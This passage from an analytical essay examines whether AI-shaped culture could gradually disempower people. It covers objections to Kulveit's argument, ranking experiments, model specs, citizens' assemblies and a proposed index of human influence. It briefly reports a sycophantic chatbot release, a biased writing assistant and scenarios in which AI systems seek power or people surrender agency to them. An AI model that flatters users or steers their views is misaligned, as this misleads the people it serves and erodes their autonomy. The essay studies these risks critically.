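**Surviving alternatives.** AI help can make writing from different cultures more alike, and models trained on machine text tend to lose rare material. Institutional differences work against this loss of variety. Jedlička notes that the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results. If so, people in one country may still be able to see what they have lost by looking at another. The comparison helps less if both countries use the same few models, or if the older way of life survives only as a curiosity, as in Kulveit and colleagues' milder outcome.

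Of the five, noticing seems the most vulnerable, and the others depend on it. People have kept much of their ability to object and organise, but they use it against harms they can identify.

### Indifferent ideas

An idea that no longer depends on people to spread will not necessarily harm them. A reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out that most of the world's ideas already spread without help from the Xhosa, and that this has not made those ideas harmful to the Xhosa. If ideas are selected regardless of people's welfare, their effects on people should vary widely, and many should be harmless.

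The objection succeeds against the claim that machine culture would actively oppose human life, but it is weaker against the possibility of harm as a side effect. A builder who is indifferent to frogs may still drain their pond. If an idea spreads faster when people give it their money, time or attention, selection favours versions that draw more of these from people, whether or not anyone intends it. So the danger depends on how much using people helps an idea spread, which could be a lot while people still own most resources and run the computers.

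### Votes, property and police

Another reader, who lives in Belgium, asked how culture could disempower someone whose legal rights remained intact. The reader expected the police to stop any attacker, human or robot, investments to pay dividends even if wages disappeared, and voters to remove a government that stopped protecting people or their property. In the reader's view, removing these protections would take a coup or cancelled elections, which people already worry about under other names.

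Kulveit replied with outcomes that don't require a coup. People might come to see AIs as humanity's rightful successors and give them their wealth. They might choose to spend their lives attached to machines that produce constant pleasure, or accept ever more limits on their freedom in the name of preventing harm. In the essay he writes that the Xhosa, given a vote, would have voted to kill their cattle. This is less certain than he suggests, because many obeyed out of duty or under threat, and a secret ballot could have revealed how many had doubts. Voting can therefore protect people from a norm only if they still privately reject it.

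Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes an economic version of the objection. It argues that although AI may produce most of culture, people decide what sells as long as they have the money. It also expects that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, so others will copy those who use it well. Because the harm would come gradually, people would have time to respond, with AI's help.

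Kulveit answered that economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely produces them. He gave the example of the philosopher William MacAskill, who has no superhuman powers of persuasion but helped build a set of ideas for which many people have given up careers and money. The example shows that ideas can redirect wealth, but not that they do so against people's considered wishes, since many of those donors would presumably defend their choice. Davidson's point about copying holds for harms that affect only some people, such as addiction to a chatbot, but not for harms that everyone shares, because there is no unharmed group for comparison.

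People can also keep legal power while losing real influence. Kulveit notes that British officials still do many things in the name of a king who has little say in them. A commenter objected that kings lost their power mainly through bloodshed, citing the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II. The commenter accepted that writers such as Voltaire had also talked some aristocrats into giving up privileges. But Voltaire had few equally witty rivals, while AI could make good writing plentiful. Even if only 1% of AI writers defended human interests, their work might be nearly as engaging as that of the other 99%, and readers could pick the message they preferred. This would be reassuring if people preferred messages that are good for them, but the experiments with flattering chatbots suggest that many do not.

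Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths because customers dislike it, and people who still use such systems become a minority whose warnings sound like insults. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it less likely than AI systems seeking power or people using AI to take it.

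### When does a poor choice become a loss of freedom?

The Belgian reader was not persuaded by Kulveit's list. In the reader's view, people who give their wealth to machines because a clever argument convinced them are still using their freedom, though badly. People already waste money and time, and the reader saw no sharp line between that and the waste Kulveit fears.

Sharma and colleagues offer a partial answer. In their account, a person loses power when she acts on false beliefs, or on judgments that do not reflect her own deeper values. Changing her behaviour or deferring to someone else does not always count as a loss. A person who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has a satellite receiver has lost a skill but can still go where she wants. By this standard, a well-informed person who gives her savings to an AI because she values its future has chosen freely, but someone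 who does so after months of flattery may not have.

The objection is also much weaker for norms than for purchases. Someone who answers messages at midnight because all her colleagues do is choosing the best option available to her under the norm, not the norm itself. Many people can each make a reasonable choice like this and together produce a working culture that none of them wanted.

### Earlier media

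People have worried about new media before, and most societies coped. Farrell, Gopnik and others, whom Guilbeault and colleagues cite, compare large AI models to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press, which also reorganise what many people know. A reader of Kulveit's essay proposed social media as a test of its argument. Platforms already spread ideas even when the people who believe them are not sensible or successful, so the reader reasoned that the results should have been catastrophic if Kulveit were right. The reader concluded that mild versions of the threat were likely, but put the chance of a version that threatened humanity's existence at perhaps 10%, assuming people would have trustworthy AI advisers.

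Kulveit and colleagues reply that a printing press could not write, read or choose a book. People did the thinking at every stage, and AI could replace them at each one. So far, this difference depends more on what AI might do than on what it has done.

The record of earlier media is not entirely comforting either. Jedlička notes that printing helped to spread the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the long religious conflicts that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. Europe adjusted, but only after many people had died. He also warns of survivorship bias, since only societies that coped with their inventions are still around to draw confidence from the record. A norm can also be unwanted without threatening anyone's existence, so the absence of a catastrophe does not show that societies can resist norms they do not want.

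### Groups that keep human skills

Competition between groups might protect people who continue to think for themselves. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, test this with a model in which each generation copies the most skilled person it can find. Copies usually fall short of the original, but a few lucky ones surpass it. In a group of N learners, the best new learner is expected to have a skill of

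z − α + β(ln N + 0.58)

Here z is the skill of the person being copied, α is the typical error in copying, and β is how widely the results vary. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both α and β, somewhat for people who only ask it for suggestions and much more for people who let it do the work.

The table applies one of their sets of assumptions to 100 learners. The starting values, α = 4 and β = 1, are illustrative. With suggestions, the error falls by 20% and the variation by 5%. When AI does the work, both fall by half.

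| Use of AI | Average learner compared with the person copied | Best learner compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| For suggestions | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| To do the work | −1.7 | +0.6 |

People who let AI do the work are better off on average, so others copy them. But their group's best performance improves most slowly, and after enough generations it falls behind. In one of Zhong and colleagues' simulations, it took 18 generations for the group that used AI for suggestions to overtake the group that let AI do the work.

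The protection works only if groups keep largely to themselves. In the main comparison, the more careful use of AI took over only when people had more than about 90% of their encounters within their own group. When everyone mixed freely, letting AI do the work took over instead. The internet and a few shared chatbots make such isolation rare. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. The model also describes skills with a measurable benefit, and a group with kinder norms may have no comparable advantage over its neighbours. Even norms that gave groups a large advantage spread slowly among the clans of New Guinea.

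### Machines as teachers

Machines could also strengthen the social learning that resistance depends on. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan, 2024) simulates 100 people who build on each other's inventions. They learn either from the most successful person they know or from an algorithm that recommends the best next step anyone has discovered. In every network, the population did best with a mixture of the two. When people had only one contact on average, the best results came from taking about 70% of lessons from the algorithm. The best share was lower when people had more contacts.

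The result fits a patient with a rare illness who finds a stranger's useful advice through a ranked feed. It also suggests that people should not learn everything from machines, even good ones. But Czaplicka and colleagues assume an algorithm that has access to the true value of every invention and always recommends the most valuable. Real ranking algorithms mostly predict what people will do next. No algorithm could be given the true value of a norm, because people disagree about what it is.

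### Who decides that a change is unwanted?

Sahoo's idea of capture is hard to test, because people who complain about their culture are not fully captured, and the contentment of those who are happy with it may be a symptom. A critic could then dismiss any answer people gave, and could call almost any change capture. Kulveit and colleagues observe that most people in history would have thought the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Yet few people who live with it would accept that someone had hijacked their minds.

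People can judge a culture that has shaped them. Many Chinese reformers grew up among women with bound feet and still came to oppose the practice. People hold several values at once, and can use one to criticise another. But evidence suggests that culture makes some changes hard to see. Most people who received one-sided suggestions from a writing assistant, for example, thought the suggestions were balanced.

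A fair test of whether a change in norms is unwanted would need evidence from outside the changed culture. Suppose people in a town apologise less often after five years with flattering chatbots. Researchers could explain to some residents how the change came about and let them spend a month with a community that had kept the old habit. If most then wanted the habit back, that would be good evidence that the change was unwanted. If they still preferred to apologise less, outsiders should be slow to overrule them. Whoever chooses the explanation and the community can still influence the result.

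Sahoo would give the decision to citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minorities. They would set rules for each kind of cultural AI before companies released it, so that the product could not alter the members' preferences first. The assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, which Sahoo admits is too slow to keep pace with AI, so new kinds of product would have to wait for permission. The plan protects people from a drift they would not notice. But it also uses today's values to restrict how values change in the future, and some of today's values are probably mistaken.

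### The risk of freezing norms

The opposite danger is that AI assistants keep old norms in place. An assistant designed in 1850 to serve Chinese mothers faithfully would have helped them find good husbands for their daughters, and therefore helped them bind the girls' feet. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this danger. Each person in the model has a personal AI assistant that records her values and acts on that record. The assistant learns from her, but it also draws her back towards her past values, while the values that would suit her circumstances keep changing.

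If everyone faces the same steady change, their equations imply that people's values trail behind their circumstances by

lag = (v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Here v is how fast circumstances change and w is how strongly people learn from their own experience. The assistant pulls its user towards the record with strength α (not the copying error of the previous model) and updates the record at rate λ. Without an assistant, α is zero and the lag is v/w. If α is 0.2 and λ is 0.05, the lag is five times as long as it would be without an assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces this to 1.4 times.

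People in the model also use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not either is suited to current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a trust trap, in which a user can remain satisfied with her assistant while both fail to keep up with changes in the world.

This is a mathematical exercise, and nobody has measured such a lag in real users. It also assumes that some set of values is best for the circumstances and that people benefit from adopting it. By that measure, a person who defies an unjust but well-enforced norm has the wrong values. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and note that resistance can be a moral duty.

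They recommend assistants that adapt as people change, whereas some of Kulveit's critics hope that AI will protect people by holding values steady. Each remedy worsens the problem the other is meant to solve. An assistant that updates slowly would have delayed the end of foot-binding, while one that updates quickly would adapt to any habit that a feed or another chatbot had taught its user. The right speed depends on why the user changed her mind, which a record of her requests does not show.

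## Ways to change what gets selected

Besides changing how quickly an assistant adapts to its user, measures to influence which norms survive can act on the ranking algorithms that determine what people see, the models that generate text, the people who read it, and the institutions through which people make collective decisions. Most of the experimental evidence concerns ranking. It mainly shows how to reduce hostility between political camps, which is a different problem from a harmful norm that a whole society shares.

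### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking favours content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, X's system for attaching corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's work, and software predicts each rating with a formula that Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter published in 2022:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

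A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The average rating is μ, and iᵤ is how generous this rater usually is. The software places each rater (fᵤ) and each note (fₙ) on a scale of viewpoint, which it infers from who tends to agree with whom. The note's own helpfulness, iₙ, measures the approval that viewpoint cannot explain. X generally shows a note only if iₙ reaches about 0.4.

Suppose μ and iᵤ add up to 0.2 for everyone, and raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. The +1 camp gives a note 0.9 on average and the −1 camp gives it 0.1. The equation fits if fₙ is 0.4 and iₙ is 0.3, so the note stays hidden. A second note gets 0.7 from the +1 camp and 0.6 from the −1 camp, so its iₙ is 0.45 and it appears. If the +1 camp supplied nine-tenths of the ratings, the first note would have the higher plain average (0.82 against 0.69), but its iₙ would still be 0.3.

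Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note reduces later reposts of a post by about 46%. Over the post's whole life the reduction is only about 11%, because most sharing happens before the note appears. Most proposed notes never appear, and the system probably works worst on the most divisive questions.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered, removed or added posts among the top 30 to 50 items in each feed. The analysis covers 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including a control group with ordinary feeds.

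| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned | No clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | No clear change |
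| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No clear change |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, or about two and a half years of the national trend. Participants became warmer towards their opponents but cooler towards their own side. The rankers had no clear effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents or knowledge of the news.

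This evidence would be weak on its own because the researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests of rankers that did nothing would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. But all five estimates for polarization were in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size when they moved hostile posts down. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to bridging in the strict sense, had no clear effect of its own, though the differences between the rankers were too small to say which was best.

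In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker for everyone. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones. The team also expects less polarized users to share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians to start writing for the new formula. Writing for the formula could weaken the ranker, since writers might learn which phrases the software rates as compassionate and add them to the same attacks.

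### Consensus and accuracy

People can also agree on something false. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024; fuller version published in 2026) compared bridging with a ranker designed to make groups more accurate. About 500 Americans voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, and three were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. About 1,000 other people then stated their views on each topic before and after reading three posts about it.

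The bridging feed contained the posts with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes. The accuracy-seeking feed showed liberals the posts that conservatives had upvoted and liberals had not, and did the reverse for conservatives, in the hope of exposing both to inconvenient facts. A personalised engagement feed showed people the posts their own side had upvoted most. An unpersonalised engagement feed showed everyone the posts with the most votes, up or down.

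The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 readers from each feed and compared them. In the table, 50% would mean no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging feed gained more consensus | Accuracy-seeking feed gained more accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% |
| Unpersonalised engagement | 38% | 17% |
| Random posts | 35% | 67% |
| Each other | 33% | 57% |

People who saw the personalised engagement feed found their posts more insightful than people who saw other feeds did, but they gained the least consensus and accuracy. Bridging did better than the engagement feed but worse than choosing posts at random. One possible reason is that the bridging rule rewarded only balance, so a post with five upvotes from each side would outrank one with 60 from one side and 50 from the other.

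The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports that the accuracy-seeking ranker improved factual judgments compared with engagement ranking. In the 2024 results, this holds only for the personalised kind. The results also varied a lot by topic, there were only three forecasts, and every group of 100 came from the same 200 or so readers of each feed. The experiment is better evidence that simple ranking rules affect beliefs than that any one rule is best.

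### Norms on which both sides agree

Neither experiment tested a norm that both camps accept, and bridging could make such a norm harder to change. In nineteenth-century China, families who disagreed about much else would have approved of advice on binding a daughter's feet, and a reformer's post against the practice would have offended nearly all of them. The Community Notes formula gives a low iₙ to a note that both camps dislike, whether the note is false or correct but not yet accepted.

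Ranking moral outrage lower carries a similar risk. Outrage often fuels pointless hostility, but people also use it to defend good norms and attack bad ones. A ranker that demotes outrage could demote a campaigner's post against a widely accepted cruelty along with posts that merely insult people.

Letting users choose their own rankers could give such a campaigner a better chance. *Cura* (2023) describes software that predicts which posts a chosen group of curators would upvote. Different groups of Reddit users produced very different feeds from the same posts, each close to the curators' own tastes. Members of the Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related networks use or create custom feeds. A minority could keep an older way of living visible in such a feed. But people will choose a feed that challenges a norm only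 if they have some reason to question it, and many never change a default setting.

### Rules for what models write

Developers can act before anyone ranks a text, by changing how their models write. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of its intentions, OpenAI promised not to allow the use of its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that a revision in October 2026 left these commitments unchanged.

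OpenAI's revised Model Spec makes human agency one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side, and it should not treat its guess about what a user wants to hear as such a request.

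The Spec also covers choices that people might reject on reflection. If a user may regret sending an angry email, GPT can raise that possibility. It should not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision, because that would replace her judgment with its own. Another new default, to follow relevant social norms, could conflict with this aim when the norm itself is the problem. For example, in a town where people had stopped apologising, an assistant that followed this default might leave apologies out of the letters it drafted.

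Models do not always follow the rules written for them. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it released its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. It acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

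*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers for compliance. Its software takes a rule from a developer's document, generates prompts meant to test it, and has other models grade the replies. GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average against OpenAI's rules, but lower on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, and the graders can share the faults of the models they grade. Auditing replies separately could also miss a slow change in norms. If a chatbot gives millions of people the same sensible advice about when to apologise, every reply may pass while the population's habits shift. Outsiders also haven't settled what a good set of rules should contain. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing one.

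Provenance labels show where a text or picture came from. A developer can attach a signed record of a file's origin, or watermark a text by slightly favouring some words in a pattern that software can detect. A screenshot removes the record, and thorough rewriting can erase the watermark. Even a label that survives may not make a text less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2025 that policy arguments persuaded Americans about equally well whether or not a label attributed them to AI. Labels can have more effect when software acts on them, as when Deezer excludes AI-made tracks from its recommendations.

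### Preparing readers

Prebunking means warning people about manipulative techniques before they meet them. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices, and showed some as YouTube advertisements. Viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques when tested within about a day. A related method uses online games to teach players how to spread fake news, but critics found that the games mostly made players more suspicious of both true and false news.

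Prebunking works best on messages that contain a recognisable trick, but norms can spread without one. Warnings also did not protect people from a biased writing assistant whose suggestions seemed reasonable.

For shared norms, it may help more to tell people what others privately think. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most of the young married men they studied supported women's right to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Learning the true figure increased the share willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service by about nine percentage points. This method can weaken a norm that people follow only because they misjudge what others think. But once most people have come to approve of a bad norm, publishing the true figures would strengthen it.

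### Deliberation with and without machines

Language models can help groups find statements they agree on. In 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of small British groups each wrote a private opinion on a political question. A language model drafted many possible group statements, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. The software combined these predictions to select a few drafts for the group to rank. Members then criticised the winning draft, and the language model revised it.

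Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also reflected the minority's criticisms, not just the majority's view. The method applies bridging to writing rather than ranking, and it has the same weakness. The software selects for predicted approval, so a vague statement or a shared prejudice could win. Whoever trains the model could also bias its drafts in ways a small group would be unlikely to notice.

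Citizens' assemblies give ordinary people more time and evidence to consider an issue. In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens chosen to resemble the wider population spent five weekends studying the country's constitutional ban on abortion, which two-thirds of voters had approved in 1983. In their final ballots, 64% favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In 2018, 66% of voters voted to repeal the ban.

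Opinion in Ireland had been shifting for decades, so the assembly did not cause the whole change. But its members came close to the public's later verdict, while many politicians had expected voters to be more cautious. Such an assembly offers some evidence about what a society would reject on reflection, which ordinary surveys rarely provide. It can examine a norm that every political camp accepts, if somebody puts it on the agenda.

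### An index of human influence

Regulators could act earlier if they could measure how much influence people still have over their culture. Sahoo proposes an index for this, made up of four parts between 0 and 1:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The weights add up to 1, and a citizens' assembly would set them.

| Part | What it measures |
|---|---|
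| Production | The share of people's attention that goes to work made mainly by humans |
| Selection | The share of decisions about distribution that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's reach |
| Participation | Time people spend interacting with people, as a share of all time with people or AI |
| Diversity | The variety of AI output divided by the variety of human output, up to a maximum of 1 |

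If a country scored 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 and gave each part equal weight, its index would be about 0.58.

Participation would be the easiest part to measure, through time-use surveys and, with privacy safeguards, device records. But these measures would not distinguish time spent flattering oneself with a chatbot from time spent using it to prepare for a difficult talk with a sister. Production is measurable for music, because streaming services count plays, but much harder to measure for text that a person and a model wrote together.

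Selection depends on the definition of "meaningful". Sahoo's definition requires a person with authority to override the algorithm, and a record showing that such people override it often enough. A company could meet that test by having staff make thousands of trivial changes.

The diversity score has the most serious flaw, because it can rise when human writing becomes less varied. Sahoo measures variety by entropy, which is highest when all categories are equally common. Suppose a country has four equally common storytelling traditions, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. If 85% of AI stories follow one tradition and 5% follow each of the others, their entropy is about 0.85 bits, and dividing by the human figure gives a score of 0.42. If human writers then copy the AI stories until their own have the same mix, the score rises to a perfect 1. Sahoo recognises that a shrinking human baseline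 would require recalibration. Entropy also doesn't depend on which traditions are present, so four foreign ones could replace the local four without lowering the score.

A regulator would review any part that fell by more than a set number of points in a year. With a limit of five points, a part could fall by four points a year for a decade, from 90 to 50, without triggering a review. The proposal is meant to detect gradual change, so the regulator would also need a limit on the total fall.

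Even an accurate index would measure who makes and spreads a culture, not whether its members want the norms they have. People alone produced, selected and passed on foot-binding, for example. To detect unwanted norms, researchers would do better to ask the same questions every year about what people do, what they approve of and what they think others approve of.

### Losing users to rivals

A platform that ranks for something other than engagement may lose users to one that ranks for engagement. Lorenz-Spreen, one of Burton's co-authors, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) that a better algorithm has little value if people leave the platform.

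The Ranking Challenge suggests that platforms can change their ranking without losing much of their users' time. Its rankers reduced desktop use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers don't know why the platforms differed. A chronological feed seems to reduce use much more, since it cut time on Facebook by about a fifth in the 2020 experiment.

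Participants also reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was one of the two rankers that clearly reduced polarization, so a company might have to accept less satisfied users to get that reduction. The ranker Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic caused no clear decline in reported experience. The experiment leaves competition largely untested, because participants had agreed to take part and no rival was offering them a more exciting feed.

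Burton and colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary. A rule that applied to every platform would protect firms that changed their rankers from losing out to competitors that didn't, much as joint pledges protected families who stopped binding their daughters' feet. A firm that made its chatbot less flattering could face the same competitive disadvantage.

### Giving governments power over culture

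A government with the power to protect a culture from harmful ideas can also use that power against its critics. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, forbid the manipulation of popularity rankings and require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations. The same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", which gives officials a reason to demand that companies demote dissent.

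Sahoo's plan carries some of this risk, because its citizens' assemblies would make binding decisions for regulators to enforce. The safeguards include rotating membership, independent facilitators and court review. Sahoo concedes that organised interests could still capture an assembly, and that asking what a community values could fix in place an identity its own members dispute. The assemblies might also choose to hand more of their culture to AI. Sahoo would allow this but keep the means to reverse that choice.

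The risk depends partly on what a law requires. If it makes platforms offer a choice of rankers, publish ranking weights or give researchers access to feeds, officials get little say over which ideas spread. They get much more if it makes platforms promote "constructive" posts, because someone has to decide what counts as constructive. A ranker that demotes moral outrage would be especially useful to a government that wanted to quieten protest, even if the ranker's inventors meant only to make politics less bitter.

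Advisory assemblies and anonymous surveys of private opinion carry less of this danger and can still address norms that everyone shares. A government can ignore their findings or choose their questions, but it cannot use them to hide a post. Ireland's assembly could not change the constitution itself, and its recommendation went to parliament and then to voters in a secret ballot.
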